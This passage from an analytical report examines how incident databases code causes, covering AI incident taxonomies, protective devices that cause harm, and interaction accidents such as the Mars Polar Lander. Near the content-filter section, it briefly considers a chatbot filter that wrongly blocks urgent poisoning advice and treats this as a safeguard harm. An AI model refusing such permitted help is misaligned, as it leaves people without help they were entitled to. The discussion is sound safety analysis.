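The totals for "human" and "intentional" are close, at 375 and 362, possibly because the model mostly used "human" for deliberate misuse, such as fraud, and put incidents involving honest human mistakes under "AI". Confirming this would take a cross-tabulation, not just separate totals. The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes the classifications on a separate site, where users can filter incidents by entity and timing.

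MIT also sorts incidents by subject into domains and subdomains. One subdomain, "overreliance and unsafe use", describes something people do with a system, but each incident receives only one subdomain. Mylius acknowledges that the language model makes mistakes, but it writes a short justification for every classification, which helps people trace them.

### "Good morning"

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The caption was "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. The Times of Israel's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* reports that the officers relied solely on the translation and that no Arabic-speaking officer read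 the post before the arrest. After questioning him, the police realised their mistake and released him.

The AI Incident Database's record of *Incident 72* has 26 reports and codes from every scheme. The GMF codes below come from Pittaras and McGregor, who use the incident to demonstrate that scheme.

| Scheme | Codes or notes | Cause they point to |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | Specification; high autonomy; no public sector deployment | The software did not do what its makers wanted |
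| CSET, second edition | Intangible harm: yes; note: arrested and questioned "due to translation error" | The translation |
| GMF | Translation; neural network, distributional learning; distributional bias, limited training data | The data behind the translation |
| MIT | AI; unintentional; after deployment; lack of capability or robustness | The software was not good enough |

All four rows are about Facebook's software. None of the codes in the table shows that police officers read its output and decided to arrest someone. The AIID's fields for the parties involved name Facebook as developer and deployer and list Facebook users among those harmed, but they leave out the police. The answer "no" for public sector deployment is doubtful even by CSET's definition, which depends on whether the public sector was using the system, because the officers were using it.

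The AI Incident Database does not make the same omission in *Incident 74*, in which Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a false face recognition match. It lists the police department as the deployer, and the public sector code is "yes". The Detroit police had deployed their own system, whereas the Israeli officers used a feature of a public website, which is some reason to code the cases differently. But in both cases officers acted on a machine's wrong result, and a search for public sector use would find only the Detroit arrest.

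MIT's definitions would support at least three codings of the Facebook case, and all three could be true at once. If the translation error was the main cause, the entity is AI and the timing is after deployment. If Facebook chose poor training data, the entity is human and the timing is arguably before deployment. If the police used the translation improperly, the entity is human and the timing is after deployment.

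The technical explanation is also uncertain. In the AI Incident Database (AIID) record, an annotator comments that the dialect was "presumably" poorly represented in the training data. Pittaras and McGregor's example draws on two other translation incidents and on experts' general knowledge of languages with little training data. According to a news story in the AIID's *Report 1301*, Arabic speakers told the newspaper *Haaretz* that Facebook's transliteration was not a real Arabic word, though it resembled the verb "to hurt". *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls the description of the mistake puzzling. Facebook apologised for a translation error but did not explain it in the apology quoted in the news story.

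By contrast, reporters established the human part of the story within days. A causal graph of it might look like this:

Mistranslation → officers believe the post is a threat → arrest
No Arabic speaker checks the post → arrest

The second line suggests a remedy that would very likely have worked. Arabic speakers told *Haaretz* that anyone who knew the language could see the translation was wrong. Better training data might have prevented this error, but an Arabic-speaking officer could have caught it whatever its technical cause.

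### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

Much of the causal information in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is in the rationale that a language model writes for each article to explain why the event is an incident or a hazard. The OECD's definition of an incident uses the terms "development", "use" and "malfunction", which could serve as three causal codes, but the rationales often don't separate them.

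In one example, a woman sued after Detroit police arrested her following a face recognition match. According to OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025), the system's "malfunction or misuse directly led to this harm". A malfunction would be the software developer's responsibility and misuse the police's, so this wording doesn't identify the cause that a causal code should record. The police denied the allegation, and the OECD's rationale relies on the lawsuit and a pattern of similar cases.

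Similarly, after Meta's moderation software suspended accounts that had broken no rules, OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (2025) attributed the event to "use and malfunction". Either one is enough for an event to be included in the monitor. The record also has a field for the system's task, which is "recognition/object detection" in the Detroit case. This field identifies the kind of AI involved but not why it went wrong.

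The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is another public collection that accepts submissions from anyone. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden public event that takes the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and causes or may cause harm. In this definition, the event causes the harm, and the AI system has no stated role in the event. A researcher therefore learns even less about cause from an incident's admission to AIAAIC than from its admission to the AIID.

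Combining the collections would not fill the gaps. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the AIID and AIAAIC differ so much in structure and detail that their data is complicated to combine.

### One system at a time

The AIID's schemes have different purposes but share a basic design. Most of CSET's fields describe the harm or its setting. All of GMF's codes describe one system's purpose, construction and faults. Coders can enter a human in MIT's entity field, but only in place of the AI.

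Of the four structures for causal codes, GMF uses a set of labels and adds a measure of confidence. CSET's question about the technology's link to the outcome resembles a single arrow in a causal graph, running directly from the AI system to the harm. None of the schemes lets a coder place a person, a rule or a second system between the two. CSET does ask whether the AI was interacting with another AI, which happens "very rarely" according to its guidance, but a "yes" would not show what either system did to the other.

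The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) may make this harder to change, because it requires the categories in new schemes to describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties". That is a fair aim for a database of allegations, but an accurate causal code such as "user acted without checking" can still sound like blame, unlike "generalization failure".

### The editors' defence

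Paeth and colleagues, who include several AIID editors, argue that outsiders cannot get much of the information needed to code causes in more detail. News stories rarely describe an AI model's configuration or training data. When the same model of car crashes repeatedly, the reports may contain no technical details that distinguish the crashes.

Some of the information cannot be obtained. Users can customise a language model or feed it data that its developer never sees, and logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. The system may also change during a long incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, and it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. Paeth and colleagues add that a causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Mandatory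 reporting would therefore reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

They recommend that coders record the uncertainty, as GMF does with its "known" and "potential" labels, rather than give up. They point out that similar uncertainty has not stopped aviation or cybersecurity from keeping incident records.

This is a good defence of coarse technical codes, but a much less convincing reason to leave out what people did with a system's output, which journalists can often find out by asking the police, the hospital or the victim. The work would also be manageable. Pittaras and McGregor estimate that coding an incident takes about 3 to 5 minutes with existing GMF labels, or 20 to 30 if the annotator also has to create labels. For 1,200 incidents, that is between 60 and 600 hours. A field for the human response would take extra time and often stay blank, but for the Facebook arrest a coder could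 have entered "police acted on the translation without checking it" and marked it "known".

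## Harm caused by a protective mechanism

The AI Incident Database's schemes and FDA's device problem codes mostly describe what was wrong with a system or device. They work less well when a safeguard hurts someone, because there may be nothing wrong with the safeguard. A safeguard may be a device, a rule or a software function. Protective-mechanism harm includes only harm caused by the safeguard's own action, not harm that it failed to prevent.

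### Four cases

A safeguard can play a part in harm in four ways:

- Wrong action: the mechanism acts when there is no danger, or in a way its designers did not intend. An implanted defibrillator mistakes electrical noise for a dangerous heart rhythm and gives the patient a needless shock.
- Harmful correct action: the danger is real and the mechanism acts as designed, but its action injures someone. An airbag inflates in a crash and hurts a small child.
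- Failure to act: the danger is real and the mechanism does nothing. An air sensor on a dialysis machine misses a large bubble in the line.
- Displaced risk: the mechanism changes how people behave, and the danger returns somewhere else. Nurses who have heard too many useless alarms switch the alarms off.

Strictly speaking, only wrong action and harmful correct action count as harm caused by a protective mechanism. A database still needs separate codes for all four, because the remedy for one can make another worse. A more sensitive air sensor would catch more bubbles, but it would probably also cause more false alarms, which lead nurses to switch alarms off.

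Airbags show that a protective device that causes harm while working correctly needs a different remedy from one that fails. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, attributes more than 290 US deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Carmakers had to make airbags inflate less forcefully, because more reliable airbags would not have saved those people.

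Displaced risk is well known in hospitals. According to *General guidance*, an annex to a standard for medical alarm systems, the leading reason people disable alarm signals is false, unhelpful and nuisance alarms. Some operators leave the alarm on but set its limit so high or low that it almost never sounds. In these cases the staff trust the alarm too little, which is nearly the opposite of reliance harm.

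A protective device can act wrongly without malfunctioning. Suppose a doctor sets a defibrillator to shock at heart rates above 190, and the patient's normal heartbeat reaches 195 on a run. The device shocks the patient as programmed, even though the heartbeat was not dangerous. A coder therefore has to ask both whether the device met its specifications and whether the danger was real.

### Producing harm and failing to prevent it

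In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test captures. The other is production, in which the cause helps bring about the effect through an unbroken chain of events in space and time. Hall holds that an omission, something that did not happen, can be a cause in the first sense but not the second.

The defibrillator's needless shock produces the patient's pain, because current travels from the device through a wire to the heart. The airbag likewise produces the child's injury. At the dialysis machine, the air injures the patient. That injury may depend on the sensor's failure to sound an alarm, but nothing passes from the sensor to the patient. In a coding scheme, the defibrillator and the airbag are sources of harm, and the air sensor is a failed safeguard.

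The but-for test alone would also count safeguards as causes of harm they did not produce. In Hall's example, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and there would have been no June fire, but the rain did not produce that fire. Similarly, if a defibrillator saves a patient in May and the patient dies of cancer in June, the June death depends on the rescue. No sensible database would list the defibrillator as a cause of that death, and requiring that a cause produce the harm excludes it.

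Failures to act differ from one another more than Hall's distinction suggests. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023) considers events that remove an obstacle to something else. In a cocked gun, a catch holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger only moves the catch out of the way, yet it plainly causes the shot. In Hall's story of a bombing raid, a fighter plane breaks down before its pilot receives orders to intercept a bomber. The breakdown also removes an obstacle, but few people would say it caused the bomb to explode.

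Skow argues that stopping a safeguard counts as causing the harm if the safeguard was already holding something back, but not if it had yet to begin. A lift's brake that lets go is like the catch in the gun, while an air sensor that stays silent is like the fighter that never reached the bomber. Skow defends the rule partly by pointing to how well it sorts such examples, and partly by claiming that the usual objections apply only to safeguards that had not yet begun to act. Awkwardly, the rule counts switching off life support as causing a death, whereas many people regard it as allowing one.

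Coders do not have to settle that dispute. They can often find out whether a safeguard was holding back a danger when it stopped working. This matters to an engineer because a brake that releases can cause an accident by itself, while an alarm that fails to sound does harm only if something else goes wrong.

### The rule on normal alarms

In its coding guide, IMDRF tells coders not to record a device's normal function as a problem. An infusion device's alarm is functioning normally when it sounds because the tank is empty, but if an obstruction triggers it, the obstruction is the problem. In another example, a device charged that morning gives a low-battery alarm and shuts down. The correct codes are "Premature Discharge of Battery" and "Unexpected Shutdown", not "Device Alarm System", because the alarm worked as intended.

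Without this rule, a search for faulty alarms would return many working ones. But the rule also hides one of the main sources of displaced risk. *General guidance* defines nuisance alarms as true alarms about something the operator already knows or does not need to know. A monitor that sounds 200 of these in a shift has functioned normally each time. If a nurse then silences it and misses an emergency, a coder may record a problem with how the nurse used the device, but has no reason to code the alarms that led to it.

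A working alarm can still appear in the component codes. In Example 14 of the guide, a heart pump's alarm sounds because its backup battery has expired. IMDRF codes the battery as the device problem but lists "Alarm, Audible" among the components involved. FDA does not publish the component codes, so in its public data the alarm would appear only in the narrative.

Three other examples cover a safeguard that misread a signal, one that correctly held back and one that stayed silent:

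| Example | What happened | Device problem | Finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: Implanted defibrillator | It detected electrical noise, and surgeons replaced it | Over-sensing | Device Problem Excluded | Cause Not Established |
| 3: External defibrillator | It correctly gave no shock, and the patient died | No Apparent Adverse Event | Device Problem Excluded | Cause Not Established |
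| 16: Dialysis air sensor | Air passed it without an alarm | Air/Gas in Device; Device Alarm System | No Findings Available | Cause Not Established |

All three have the same conclusion code, so anyone who searched by root cause would find them together.

In Example 2, the manufacturer tested the implant after its removal and found nothing wrong. The noise came from outside the device, so the patient had an operation to replace a working defibrillator. The health impact code for replacement records the operation, but the patient is coded as "No Clinical Signs, Symptoms or Conditions." A reader could work out from "Over-sensing" and "Device Problem Excluded" that a working device had misinterpreted outside noise, but FDA publishes only "Over-sensing."

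In Example 3, a patient collapsed, and a defibrillator correctly classified the heart rhythm as one that a shock could not treat, so it gave none. The patient died, and the event could easily be mistaken for a failure to act. The code "No Apparent Adverse Event" makes clear that the device worked correctly. But FDA reserves that code for its own staff because such events are by definition not reportable, so its database will contain few cases in which a safeguard was right to do nothing.

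Example 16 describes a failure to act, but the code "Device Alarm System" is vague. IMDRF uses the narrower code "No Audible Alarm" for Example 4, in which a monitor reportedly gave only a visual warning.

### Codes for protective measures

The alarm codes belong to group A16, protective measures problems. CISMeF's *Protective Measure Problem*, a page in a French hospital's catalogue of medical terms, gives FDA's definition of the group, which covers "any deviations from the documented specifications" of features that reduce risk to patients or caregivers. The group therefore excludes a safeguard that injures someone while meeting its specifications.

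Find-A-Code's *Protective measures problem* lists seven headings within the same group, as adopted by ICD-11, the World Health Organization's disease classification. "Failure to auto stop", "Shielding failure" and "Failure of device to self-test" describe a mechanism that fails to work, while "Premature indicator activation" describes one that acts too soon. "Device alarm system", "Fail-safe problem" and "Reset problem" could describe either.

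The FDA has broadened the meaning of one of its alarm codes. On an FDA list archived in 2009, code 1012 was "Alarm, failure to", and false and delayed alarms had their own codes. Code 1012 is now "Device Alarm System", which CISMeF's *Device Alarm System* defines as any problem associated with a device's alarm system. A count of code 1012 that spans both periods could mislead researchers, because it would combine failures to alarm with alarm problems of every kind.

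Defibrillator shocks are not among the seven headings, perhaps because shocking the heart is a defibrillator's main function and not an extra safety feature. They have separate codes. One is "Inappropriate/Inadequate Shock/Stimulation", which CISMeF's *Inappropriate Shock* defines as a shock "with incorrect energy level or at incorrect timing". The other is for a device that delivers no shock. FDA's *TPLC*, a database that brings together the agency's records on each type of device, gives the number of reports for one class of implanted defibrillators between 2021 and 2026:

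| Device problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Over-Sensing | 34,680 |
| Inappropriate/Inadequate Shock/Stimulation | 22,640 |
| Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem | 18,866 |
| Under-Sensing | 6,190 |
| Failure to Deliver Shock/Stimulation | 878 |

Reports of a wrong shock outnumber reports of no shock by about 26 to 1, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more common needless shocks are than missed ones. A patient who receives a needless shock will usually notice it and survive to report it, but if a device fails to deliver a necessary shock and the patient dies, a doctor may attribute the death to heart disease. The code for a wrong shock also combines two opposite problems, needless shocks and necessary shocks that were too weak.

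ICD-11 has a much more precise code. World Of Taxonomy's *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter defibrillator shock* reproduces the code's definition, which covers high-energy shocks given for anything other than a correctly sensed ventricular arrhythmia that meets the criteria for treatment. Its examples include shocks triggered by electrical noise or an ordinary fast heartbeat. Because someone foresaw this particular harm from this device, an ICD-11 coder can record a needless shock without deciding whether the device malfunctioned.

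For most other safeguards that work correctly but hurt someone, the nearest device problem code is "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem". The definition in CISMeF's *Adverse Event without Identified Device or Use Problem* would also cover a patient who happened to fall ill while using a device.

The manufacturer's findings could narrow this down. CISMeF's *Protective System Problem Identified* defines a finding for any problem with a system meant to prevent or warn of unsafe operation, whether or not the system met its specifications. IMDRF also has a conclusion code, "Known Inherent Risk of Device", which it applies to breast implant complications in Example 13. Together, the two codes would come close to describing harmful correct action, but FDA doesn't publish findings or conclusions.

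### Guards, parachutes and flight software

OIICS, the coding system for workplace injuries, can record a safeguard as the source of an injury. If a powered safety gate closes on a worker's hand, the gate is the source because it is the moving object. A failed safety measure can also be coded as the secondary source. Neither field has a value for the gate's causal role, so a gate that crushed a hand and a gate that was merely in the way could have the same code. In OSHA's investigation summaries, the human factor "safety devices removed or inoperative" covers a missing or broken gate but not one that closed as designed.

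NTSB findings have a category for fire protection equipment under aircraft systems, but they do not record whether a system's protective action caused the harm. A protective mechanism also caused harm in the 2004 skydiving accident, when a parachute opened too early. The NTSB's older statistics counted that accident as "miscellaneous/other".

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known aviation case. Its flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. The crews could not regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

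The software responded to the sensor as Boeing had programmed it to, so someone who examined only the software might find no malfunction. But neither aircraft was in the danger that MCAS was meant to correct, which makes this a wrong action. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the decision to let MCAS depend on a single sensor. Boeing has described MCAS as a handling aid, not an anti-stall system, so whether it counts as a protective mechanism is debatable. Coding the case under the stabiliser system and "design" would be accurate, but a search for safeguards that caused harm would not find it.

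### Reporting every actuation

Under the US regulation 10 CFR 50.73, the operator of a nuclear power reactor must report events that set off listed safety systems, automatically or manually, including the system that shuts the reactor down. This applies even if the safety system harms no one.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats an actuation as valid if it responds to plant conditions that require the system, or if someone intentionally starts the system for its safety purpose. An actuation is invalid if, for example, a technician bumps an instrument and the system responds to the false signal. Operators must report invalid actuations too, unless the system was properly out of service or had already completed its safety function. They may report most of these by telephone within 60 days instead of submitting a full written report, but they must report in writing if an invalid signal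 shuts down a running reactor.

A regulator can therefore compare invalid actuations with valid ones. The FDA cannot do this for defibrillators, because nobody has to report the shocks that saved patients. The nuclear categories do not distinguish valid actuations that cause harm, such as damage to equipment, from other valid actuations. However, the written report must describe how the safety systems responded and assess the consequences.

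Few other fields could copy the whole arrangement. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, each with trained staff and detailed logs. The alarms on one busy hospital ward in a day probably outnumber the actuations that all those reactors report in a year. Hospitals could more realistically use computers to count true and false alarms, and write reports only on those that led to harm.

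### Security updates and content filters

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its protective software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike later said the update required 21 input values but its software supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed. This counts as a wrong action because the protective software itself crashed the computers. The error was in ordinary code, so the event would probably not meet the AIID's test for an AI incident, though a faulty update to an AI guardrail could do similar damage.

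In November 2026, the US National Security Agency lost normal use of NSANet, its internal classified network, for three days. The cause was patching to close security holes in the programming language PHP. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart as expected after the patches. Matishak's sources said the disruption did not harm intelligence work on the Middle East at the agency's site in Georgia. Matishak's earlier article, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026), reports that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening. At that point it was unknown whether AI had found the vulnerability.

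This case is harder to classify than CrowdStrike's. The patches may have been faulty, which would be a wrong action, or they may have worked as intended on systems that could not handle them, which would be closer to harmful correct action. Clayton's explanation is consistent with both. A coder could also miss the patches' role altogether. The headline of CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* mentions only the vulnerability, so a coder who relied on it would wrongly record the vulnerability as the cause, although the article's summary attributes the outage to the patching.

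Content filters can cause harm in the same way. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The photographs were automatically copied to his Google account, where software that looks for images of child abuse flagged them. Google closed the account, and he lost his email, photographs and phone number. The police investigated him and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google stood by its decision.

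The three schemes on the AI Incident Database's list of taxonomies would record parts of this. These are likely codes under the schemes' definitions, not the database's own entries:

- CSET's annotators would enter an intangible harm to a specific person and a direct link to the software. They could also record how far people supervised the system.
- GMF's goal field could show that the software was looking for abuse images. It is the only field in the three schemes that would reveal a protective purpose. The technical failure might be "generalization failure".
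- MIT's codes would probably be AI, unintentional and after deployment.

If the filter had instead missed a real abuse image, GMF would list the same goal and possibly the same technical failure, and MIT's causal codes would very likely be the same too. CSET's record would show a different victim and a different harm, but not whether the software had blocked too little or too much. An engineer might respond to the father's case by making the filter less strict, which would let more abuse images through, so it is especially important for a database to distinguish these two errors.

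A mistaken refusal is harder to analyse. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and a filter blocks the answer because it mentions poison. The poison produces the injury, and the filter only stops help that had not yet begun, so on Skow's account the filter is not a cause. Coding this as a failure to act would still be a mistake, because the filter wrongly blocked the answer and its maker could correct it. The mechanism's behaviour is a better guide to coding such incidents than the philosophical account of causation.

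### Would a separate code discourage safeguards?

One objection to a code for protective-mechanism harm is that people would use it to attack safeguards. A database can count the children airbags injured, but not the children they protected. Journalists would quote the injury count, and companies might decide that a filter that blocks too much is a greater legal risk than no filter.

Airbags offer some support for this worry. After reports of deaths in the 1990s, US regulators let certain owners have switches fitted to turn their airbags off. But they also allowed less forceful airbags and later required designs that adjust to the occupant. They could not have known these changes were needed if the deaths had still been counted as ordinary crash injuries. Nuclear operators have reported invalid actuations for decades without removing the systems involved, but the law requires those systems.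 The worry is stronger for AI, because a company can often weaken a filter without asking anyone.

Databases could partly address this by publishing the harms alongside the times the safeguard was needed and worked, as the nuclear reports make possible. The AIID could not publish both, because its records leave out most such successes. Even without those figures, a code could distinguish the four cases, which would make it harder to cite a silent alarm as evidence against alarms. Leaving the code out also has a drawback, because people stop using a safeguard they find harmful or useless without waiting for a database to confirm the problem, like the nurses who switch off their alarms.

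### The nearest field in each scheme

| Scheme | Nearest field | What it records | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF codes, as FDA publishes them | Protective measures problem; adverse event without identified device or use problem | A safeguard that departed from its specifications, or harm with no apparent fault | Whether a safeguard that met its specifications caused the harm |
| OIICS | Source and secondary source | A guard or gate that injured a worker or contributed | Whether it acted wrongly, acted as designed or failed to act |
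| OSHA investigation summaries | Human factor | A safety device that was missing or not working | A working safety device that injured someone |
| NTSB findings | Aircraft system and modifier | Which system was involved and what was wrong with it | Whether the system's protective action caused the harm |
| Nuclear event reports | Valid or invalid actuation | Whether conditions called for the safety system | A separate value for harm from a valid actuation |
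| CSET, second edition | Link between the technology and the harm | That the AI system's behaviour led to the harm | Whether the system blocked too much or too little |
| GMF | Goal and technical failure | What the system was for and a likely fault | The direction of the error, and harm without a technical fault |
| MIT | Entity and intent | Whether the main cause was AI or human, and whether the outcome was expected | The system's protective purpose |

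## Harm caused by interaction between components

A safeguard that is harmless by itself can become dangerous because of what another part of the system is doing. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes an accident at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if anything went wrong in the plant. A sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and started to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low starting rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve.

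The accident is an example of interaction harm because every part worked as specified and the harm came from how the parts acted on one another. It is also an example of protective-mechanism harm, because the rule about leaving the settings alone was a protective mechanism. A database that allowed only one pattern per event would omit one of these.

### Four ways to overflow a tank

Almost every accident involves more than one component, so a code for interaction harm would be useless if it covered all of them. The chemical tank from the earlier example can overflow in four ways that call for different repairs:

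| Pattern | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single failure | The level sensor jams at a low reading | A more reliable sensor |
| Cascade of failures | A fan fails, the control cabinet overheats, and the heat makes the sensor read low | Keep the sensor's electronics out of the cabinet |
| Independent failures | The sensor jams, and the alarm's cable has come loose for an unrelated reason | Inspect both more often |
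| Interaction | Two programs each find room for 500 litres, and each pumps in 400 at the same moment | Let only one program fill the tank at a time |

A coder can distinguish the last row from the others by asking whether the tank would still overflow if every component followed its specification. The first three overflows would not happen if the sensor, fan and cable worked as specified. In the last row, the tank would still overflow because both programs already follow their specifications.

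By this test, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes began with a component failure. Even if relying on one sensor was a poor decision, accurate readings from it would not have set off the flight-control software. But the test's result depends on what the specification contains, and engineers can disagree about that.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents caused by interaction between components after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises and criticises the theory. Perrow identified two properties that make a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means a change in one part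 rapidly affects many others, so operators have little time to step in.

Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and he called them "normal" in that sense. He concluded that nobody should build such a system if these accidents would be catastrophic.

Dulac and colleagues accept the two properties but consider Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic. Perrow argues that safety measures add complexity and so make accidents more likely. This is a fair criticism of redundancy, the use of backup parts. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also improve safety by replacing a hazardous material or separating parts that need not affect each other. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how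 aircraft pass between them and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

Other researchers have pointed to "high reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, as evidence that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are loosely coupled. Anyone can check the sectors and the spacing between aircraft in air traffic control, so the reply doesn't rely only on the lack of accidents, which would make it circular. A harder problem for a database is that neither complexity nor coupling has an agreed unit or threshold, so two coders could easily disagree about whether a hospital ward is tightly coupled.

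Perrow's term for accidents caused by interaction between components, "system accident", is ambiguous. Perrow focused on failures that combine in unexpected ways, whereas Leveson uses the term for accidents in which no component has to fail. A database that added "system accident" to its code list would have to choose one of these meanings.

### Leveson's control model

Leveson's own model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands using a model of the process, which represents the state it believes the process is in. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a safety constraint, a limit on what the system may do.

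For the chemical reactor, one constraint would be that cooling must keep pace with the reaction. The computer controlled both flows, but its rule for faults applied whether or not a reaction was under way. The analyst then moves up a level and asks why the people who wrote the rule thought it was safe, and who should have checked it. STAMP extends the same analysis to managers and regulators, who control how others design and run the plant.

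Leveson developed the model partly because chains of events leave out so much. In 1995, an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to use an approach named after the Rozo radio beacon. The pilot then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request led to the wrong entry. One is that the pilot did not verify the entry, and another is that the approach chart identified Rozo as "R" while the computer required the full name. A causal graph with an arrow from the request to the wrong entry would be correct under all seven explanations, so even a graph can omit what an engineer most needs to know.

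One objection to STAMP is that it is too flexible. An analyst can find some inadequate control after any accident, so "inadequate control" explains no more than "misjudgment" does in OSHA's records unless the analyst names the constraint and the controller. Leveson criticises event chains because investigators choose arbitrarily where to stop, but STAMP analysts also have to choose where to stop, since their analysis can continue up to the legislature. The model also requires design documents and interviews, which someone coding a news story will not have.

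Evidence that STAMP works better than older methods is still limited. In 2026, 22 years after the paper that introduced the model, Leveson wrote in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that scientific evaluations and comparisons with traditional tools "are beginning". Investigators can already apply STAMP through a method called CAST.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it prepared to enter the Martian atmosphere. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded that the engines had probably shut down too soon. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* sets out the likely sequence:

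1. The three legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface. The movement could make a sensor in a leg briefly signal a touchdown.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it stored a touchdown for that leg.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed.
4. The software had not erased the stored touchdown. Now that it was allowed to act on touchdowns, it shut down the engines.
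5. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

The same false signal from the same leg could destroy the spacecraft on one landing and not on another, depending on when it began. In tests, these signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not produce two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. A signal between those lengths that began at a random time had a (*t* − 10)/10 chance of producing two readings, where *t* is its length in milliseconds. That chance is 20 per cent for 12 milliseconds and 60 per cent for 16.

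The board's findings only partly support Leveson's use of this loss as a case in which every component satisfied its requirements. The system requirements prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40. The team copied the other touchdown requirements into the separate software specification but left out this prohibition. The software specification required two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor, but the readings did not have to be recent. The program arguably met this specification, but it violated the system requirement.

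The board calls the fault a software error. A coder using the federal definition of a malfunction would have to agree, because the software did not perform as intended. The lander is therefore a clear example of interaction harm only if "specification" means the document the programmers received.

The people involved also did their own work well but coordinated poorly. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed signs of the false signals. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the false signals. A test in 1998 might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and technicians corrected the wiring without repeating the leg deployment. Even the decision to start reading the sensors early was sensible, because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other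 missions.

The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which reviewed NASA's Mars missions, named inadequate software design and systems testing as the underlying cause. Coding the case as "software" would help someone repairing the next lander, since engineers fixed the fault by adding a program line that cleared the stored touchdown signal. But if that were the only code, a search for requirements lost between two documents would miss the case, and the next lost requirement might affect hardware, such as a valve, instead of software.

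### Codes that name two components

IMDRF's device problem codes come closest to recording an interaction. Their compatibility group has one term for a device incompatible with another device and one for a device incompatible with a component or accessory. Manufacturers can also report an interoperability problem among their unpublished findings.

The code "Device-Device Incompatibility" does express a relation between two devices, that they did not work properly together. It would fit the case of the two hospital programs that exchanged a patient's weight in different units, but it would not show which program sent the weight or that the units differed. If the report covered both programs, MAUDE would have a device record for each, so a reader could at least identify the pair.

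The term fits the chemical reactor much less well. The computer and the cooling system were designed to work together, and the trouble arose only when a fault signal coincided with the addition of catalyst. A coder might record a software problem instead, although the program ran as instructed.

When the NTSB records findings about two aircraft systems, it lists them without linking one to the other. In the Asiana crash, separate findings for the autothrottle and the pilot would not show that the pilot's settings had stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed.

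OIICS gives a secondary source the same role whether it pushed, blocked, heated or misdirected the source. Suppose two robots, each following its program, reach into the same space and knock a metal part onto a worker. The part is the source and one robot is the secondary source. OIICS has no field for the other robot, so the record looks as if one robot dropped something. The combined codes in version 3 record a relation, but only for combinations that BLS anticipated.

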